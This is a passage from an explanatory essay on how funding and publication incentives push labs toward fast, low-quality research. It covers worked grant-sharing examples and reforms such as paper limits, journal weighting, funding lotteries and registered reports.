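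Other mass-produced papers use real data. A study by Tulsi Suchak and colleagues, published in *PLOS Biology* in 2025, examined 341 papers based on a large American health survey that anyone can download. All used the same approach, linking a single factor to a disease. About four such papers appeared per year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024. Of 28 reported links to depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of links tested.

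Cheap software and free data made these papers possible, so the rise has partly an outside cause, but tools alone do not explain why anyone would want to publish them. If a new tool let a fast lab in the two-lab example write 16 papers a year, still with only 3.2 sound ones, the gain from speeding up would rise from 1.47 to 2.8. If the funder divided the grant equally regardless of what the labs published, neither lab would have a reason to use the tool this way.

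Adding researchers can also strengthen the incentive to speed up, even if funding grows in proportion. When ten careful labs share a grant of 50, each gets 5, as before. But a lab that speeds up alone now gets 9.09, compared with 6.67 when there were two labs, because it takes a little from each of the nine others.

Scarcer funding could reduce the temptation to speed up, because there is less to gain. But if labs with small grants must close, scarcity can also remove careful labs altogether, much as labs disappear in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Suppose a lab must close if its grant falls below 4. With 10 to share, a careful lab that competes with a fast one gets 3.33 and closes. With 14, it would get 4.67 and survive.

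Money matters for the quality of research. Sandström and Van den Besselaar found that differences in total funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited research. Incentives could still explain more than 30% of a problem within one country, because that figure covers only differences between countries. If every country rewarded counts to the same degree, those rewards would explain none of these differences, however much harm they did.

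### Changing what counts

A funder could limit the number of papers it considers. If it asks each of the two labs for its four best papers, each gets 5 from the grant however fast it works. A lab then does better by 0.2 if it works carefully, because careful work produces more of the sound papers that both labs value. The limit works even if the funder cannot tell sound papers from unsound ones. However, a fast lab can pick the four most striking of its eight papers, so if the funder gives more money for striking results, labs regain some of their incentive to work fast.

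Britain's 2014 Research Excellence Framework used a limit like this. Universities submitted up to four pieces of work for each researcher they entered, and expert panels graded the work. Vassallo studied its effects on economics and business research and found no significant change in output per author. The exercise may also have helped concentrate the best research in elite universities. This is weak evidence about limits in general, because earlier British assessments had already used a similar limit.

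Norway takes another approach and gives more credit for papers in better journals. *Science of science* describes a 2016 comparison by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, which found that Norway's system had neither lowered the impact of its research nor shifted papers towards low-impact journals. Butler believed Australia's system had done both. A reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its conclusion that Norway's model worked better. If the 2017 reanalysis is right that Australia's research improved, Australia never had the problem that Norway's weighting may have prevented.

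Spain has paid researchers a bonus since 1989 for publishing in prestigious journals, and their output in international journals rose well above its earlier trend. Butler counts this as a success because the government wanted that increase, but the increase doesn't show whether the additional papers were sound. Researchers can also inflate measures based on citations. Smaldino and McElreath describe a group that posted six fake papers on a university server, all citing the group's own work, and saw its members' citation scores on Google Scholar rise sharply.

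Funders could also reward careful methods directly. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* simulated a lottery that gives grants at random to applicants whose methods pass a test of rigour. The lottery reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results and reviewed papers better. The test of rigour was essential, so the approach relies on reviewers recognising good methods, which is easier than knowing whether a finding is true but still takes time and skill.

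One reform is the registered report, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results before anyone knows them. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the main hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the difference, but a gap that large is hard to explain without a strong bias towards positive results in ordinary journals. A registered report still counts as only one paper, and reviewing the plan delays the start of the study, so a researcher whose job depends on the count has little reason to write one unless competitors have to do the same.
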